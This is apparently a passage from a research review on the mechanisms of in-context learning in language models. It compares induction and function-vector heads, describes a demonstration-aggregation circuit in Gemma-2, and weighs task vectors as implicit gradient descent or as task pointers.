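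Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of 50 tokens followed by a copy of it. A head's induction score is its average attention from each token in the copy to the token that followed the same token in the original sequence. They found function-vector heads using Todd and colleagues' method.

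The top 2% of heads on each score hardly overlapped, and in seven of the models they did not overlap at all. But the scores were correlated: in most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing induction heads, which here means replacing each head's output with its average over all tasks, could therefore also damage the function-vector mechanism. To separate the two, the researchers spared the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and spared the top induction heads when they removed function-vector heads.

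In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it considerably, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had about the same effect. Olsson and colleagues used a different measure, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank with size. Much of the apparent conflict with earlier work therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both few-shot accuracy and this drop in loss.

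These tests are somewhat circular because the researchers identified function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers. They reduced this circularity by choosing the heads on 26 tasks and measuring accuracy on 19 others. The choice of heads also depends on the method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their output on a task's prompts differs from the output expected from ordinary text. In one of its comparisons, this ranking shared only two of ten heads with Todd and colleagues' method.

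Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, but no induction head started as a function-vector head. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, so induction heads may help a model develop function-vector heads.

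Induction heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy in the larger models, so their link to gradient descent is less important for the implicit gradient descent account, even if every induction head performs a gradient step. The ablations do not show how function-vector heads compute their outputs, which could still involve a form of gradient descent.

### A circuit in Gemma-2

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced how information from the demonstrations reaches the final position in Gemma-2, mainly the 2-billion-parameter version. The five tasks were copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. To cut the connection between two positions, they replaced the keys and values that the later position receives from the earlier one with keys and values from a prompt of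 random words. A set of connections explains the behaviour if the model can still do the task with all other connections cut.

The simplest candidate circuit processes the demonstrations in parallel. Each output attends to its own input, and the last separator, where the model makes its prediction, attends to all the outputs and to the query. This circuit reached at least 85% of normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalisation and capitals. It lacked the connections between demonstrations that let later inputs and outputs use information from earlier ones. With these connections and ten demonstrations, the circuits reached at least 90% of normal accuracy on every task, and the same circuits did so in the 9- and 27-billion-weight versions of the model.

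The researchers then tested what information the last separator takes from the outputs. Replacing it with information from other correct examples of the same task did not reduce accuracy, so the particular words did not matter. With mismatched pairs such as "France → London", the model failed at four of the five tasks. It kept more than 90% of its accuracy on the fifth, matching athletes to sports, which required only the information that the inputs were people and the outputs were sports. This case of task recognition explains, on a small scale, why random labels sometimes do little damage.

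Von Oswald and colleagues' construction for gradient descent weights each demonstration by its input's similarity to the query. In another test, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the key or query vectors in the final aggregation step with ones from other prompts for the same task, which contained different words. This should disrupt any matching by similarity, but accuracy hardly changed on any of the five tasks. The result counts equally against this construction and copying from the nearest neighbours as descriptions of the aggregation step.

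This doesn't exclude gradient descent with explicit weights, though. A model could add up each demonstration's contribution to the weights and apply the total to the query in a later layer, so it wouldn't need to compare inputs in the aggregation step. A single rule also covers every query in these tasks, so a model would gain little from preferring similar examples. In text classification, an earlier study that Bakalova and colleagues discuss did find that information flowed most strongly from demonstrations similar to the query, but it based this finding on similarities between activations.

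### Fitted parameters or a pointer

A task vector could be a fitted implicit model or a pointer that selects a task the language model learned in pretraining. The extraction experiments are compatible with both. When Hendel and colleagues converted task vectors into the tokens each vector made most probable, the lists sometimes included words that describe the task, such as "English" for translation from French. One would expect this of a pointer, but a fitted model of a familiar task might contain the same information. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* develops a pointer theory, in which the language model retrieves a known task concept and adds it to the representation of the query.

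Mappings that the model has never learned should separate the two readings, because a pointer can only select a task the model already knows. Standard tasks such as antonyms and capitals are of little use here, since any large language model knows them. A better test would use arbitrary mappings, such as the "Baz" and "Rud" classes with a randomly chosen boundary, and check whether a vector extracted from the demonstrations makes the model apply that boundary to new queries. Neither Hendel and colleagues nor Todd and colleagues report such a test.

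Addition tasks come a little closer to parameter fitting, because the model has to infer a number from the prompt. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B demonstrations in which each output was the input plus a fixed whole number k. They traced the model's few-shot ability on this task to three attention heads. However, the model can already add, and subtracting the input from the output of any single demonstration gives k without gradual fitting. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues, in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, studied the later stage of such problems and found representations of partial sums when models added three numbers.

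Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, test the fitted reading most directly. They analysed linear-attention models trained on regression prompts with a blank "arrow" token between each input and output. The arrow tokens come to hold weighted sums of the demonstrations, with inputs and outputs summed separately. A task vector is then a single blended demonstration (x̄, ȳ), and later layers can take a gradient step on it. This would explain how a reusable vector can exist in von Oswald and colleagues' design.

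One gradient descent step from zero weights on a single demonstration gives weights proportional to the rank-one matrix W = ȳx̄ᵀ. Dong and colleagues infer that task vectors should fail on two-way tasks, such as swapping the case of a letter, where "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". Their proof uses the fact that a rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same vector. If W turns x into y and y into x, then y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice must return x, so c² = 1, and y can only be x or −x.

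The test used Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. The table compares the model's accuracy when the demonstrations are in the prompt with its accuracy when a task vector replaces them.

| Task | One way, demonstrations | One way, vector | Both ways, demonstrations | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
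| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

The vectors did much worse on the two-way tasks, even where the demonstrations still worked well. But the vectors succeeded at copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), which Dong and colleagues identify with the two permitted cases, y = x and y = −x.

The prediction was correct, but the argument behind it would also rule out capitalising alone, which the task vector did with 91% accuracy. If a rank-one matrix sends every letter to a multiple of one vector, it can't produce 26 different capitals. Adding the query itself to the result, as a skip connection does, could fix this, because capitalising could then consist of adding a fixed vector a to any lower-case letter. But a rank-one matrix could then also handle both directions, by adding a to lower-case letters and subtracting it from upper-case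 ones. So neither version of the argument predicts success in one direction and failure when the task requires both.

The dummy query is another possible explanation. If it is a lower-case letter, the vector may already encode "make it upper case" when the researchers record it, and would then be wrong for half of the test queries. A pointer would fail in the same way, so the experiment shows that one vector does not always capture what the model learned from the demonstrations, but not that the vector is a fitted linear model.

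### Refinement and prediction error

If demonstrations fit an implicit model, more of them should improve the task vector. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, extracted task vectors from Gemma 3 models after 0 to 32 demonstrations. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from longer prompts gave higher accuracy when inserted into a prompt without demonstrations. This is consistent with gradient descent, but a vector that only points to a task could also become more definite with more examples. On the other two tasks, which involved counting, the models learned from more demonstrations but the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy, so a single vector apparently did not contain what the models had learned.

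Li and colleagues also looked for transferable vectors at other tokens and found them mainly at the colon just before each answer, although a simple probe could identify the task at nearly every token. Akyürek and colleagues' hand-built transformer would behave differently, because it passes its current weights from one demonstration to the next. Gemma 3 seems to assemble a usable vector just before each answer. It could do so by summing over the demonstrations, as in a single gradient step, or by aggregating them in some other way.

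Refinement across layers would be stronger evidence, since each step of gradient descent works on the errors that earlier steps left. In the running example, the first three steps add 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to the weight. If someone removed the first layer's contribution, the next two layers should add 1 and 0.5 instead of 0.5 and 0.25, because the errors they receive would be larger. Layers that each supply a fixed part of a pointer would not compensate. The ablation studies above measured the effect on accuracy, not on the outputs of later heads, and none of them tested the successive updates by the standard of causal abstraction.

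*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that each demonstration adds a small task signal, and that the function vector is approximately the sum of these signals. This matches one gradient step from zero, but it also matches Bayesian inference, where each independent example adds evidence to the log-odds of a task. The sum is only approximate because the model gives more weight to examples that reveal the task clearly than to ambiguous ones. This weighting comes mostly from the match between keys and queries, and less consistently from the values. The main adjustment is therefore in a different place than in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, where the values contain the errors. The model's weighting is closer to the softmax form of gradient descent for classification, where poorly fitted examples receive more attention.

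Bakalova and colleagues' experiment with ambiguous verbs comes closer to a test of error-driven learning. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same present and past forms, so "put → put" could be an example of the past tense or of copying. When seven of the ten demonstrations used such verbs, Gemma-2 was still 95% accurate. The parallel circuit's accuracy fell from 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts to 56% on these, mostly because it copied the query. Adding connections between demonstrations restored accuracy to about 90%.

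The researchers then replaced what the final position receives from the unambiguous examples with activations from a prompt in which every example was unambiguous. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though these activations also came from correct past-tense pairs. An example like "go → went" evidently contributes something different after "put → put" than after "see → saw".

A learner that corrects its errors would behave like this. After several ambiguous examples it expects copying, so "went" is a surprise and causes a large update, while after other clear examples the update is small. A learner that only added up independent evidence would give "go → went" the same weight in both prompts. But the earlier examples may instead identify which rival task to rule out, which would change the contribution of "go → went" without any comparison between a prediction and an answer. Hu and colleagues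 report a similar effect for addition, in which later demonstrations suppress mistakes in the signal from earlier ones. This too could be error correction, or it could result from how the heads combine noisy signals.

To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to vary how strongly the model expects a demonstration's answer and measure how much that demonstration adds to the function vector. If the model implements gradient descent on squared error, the contribution should be proportional to the error. Zhou and colleagues' work on structural priming comes closest to such a test, but none of the studies of task and function vectors described here has measured this relationship.
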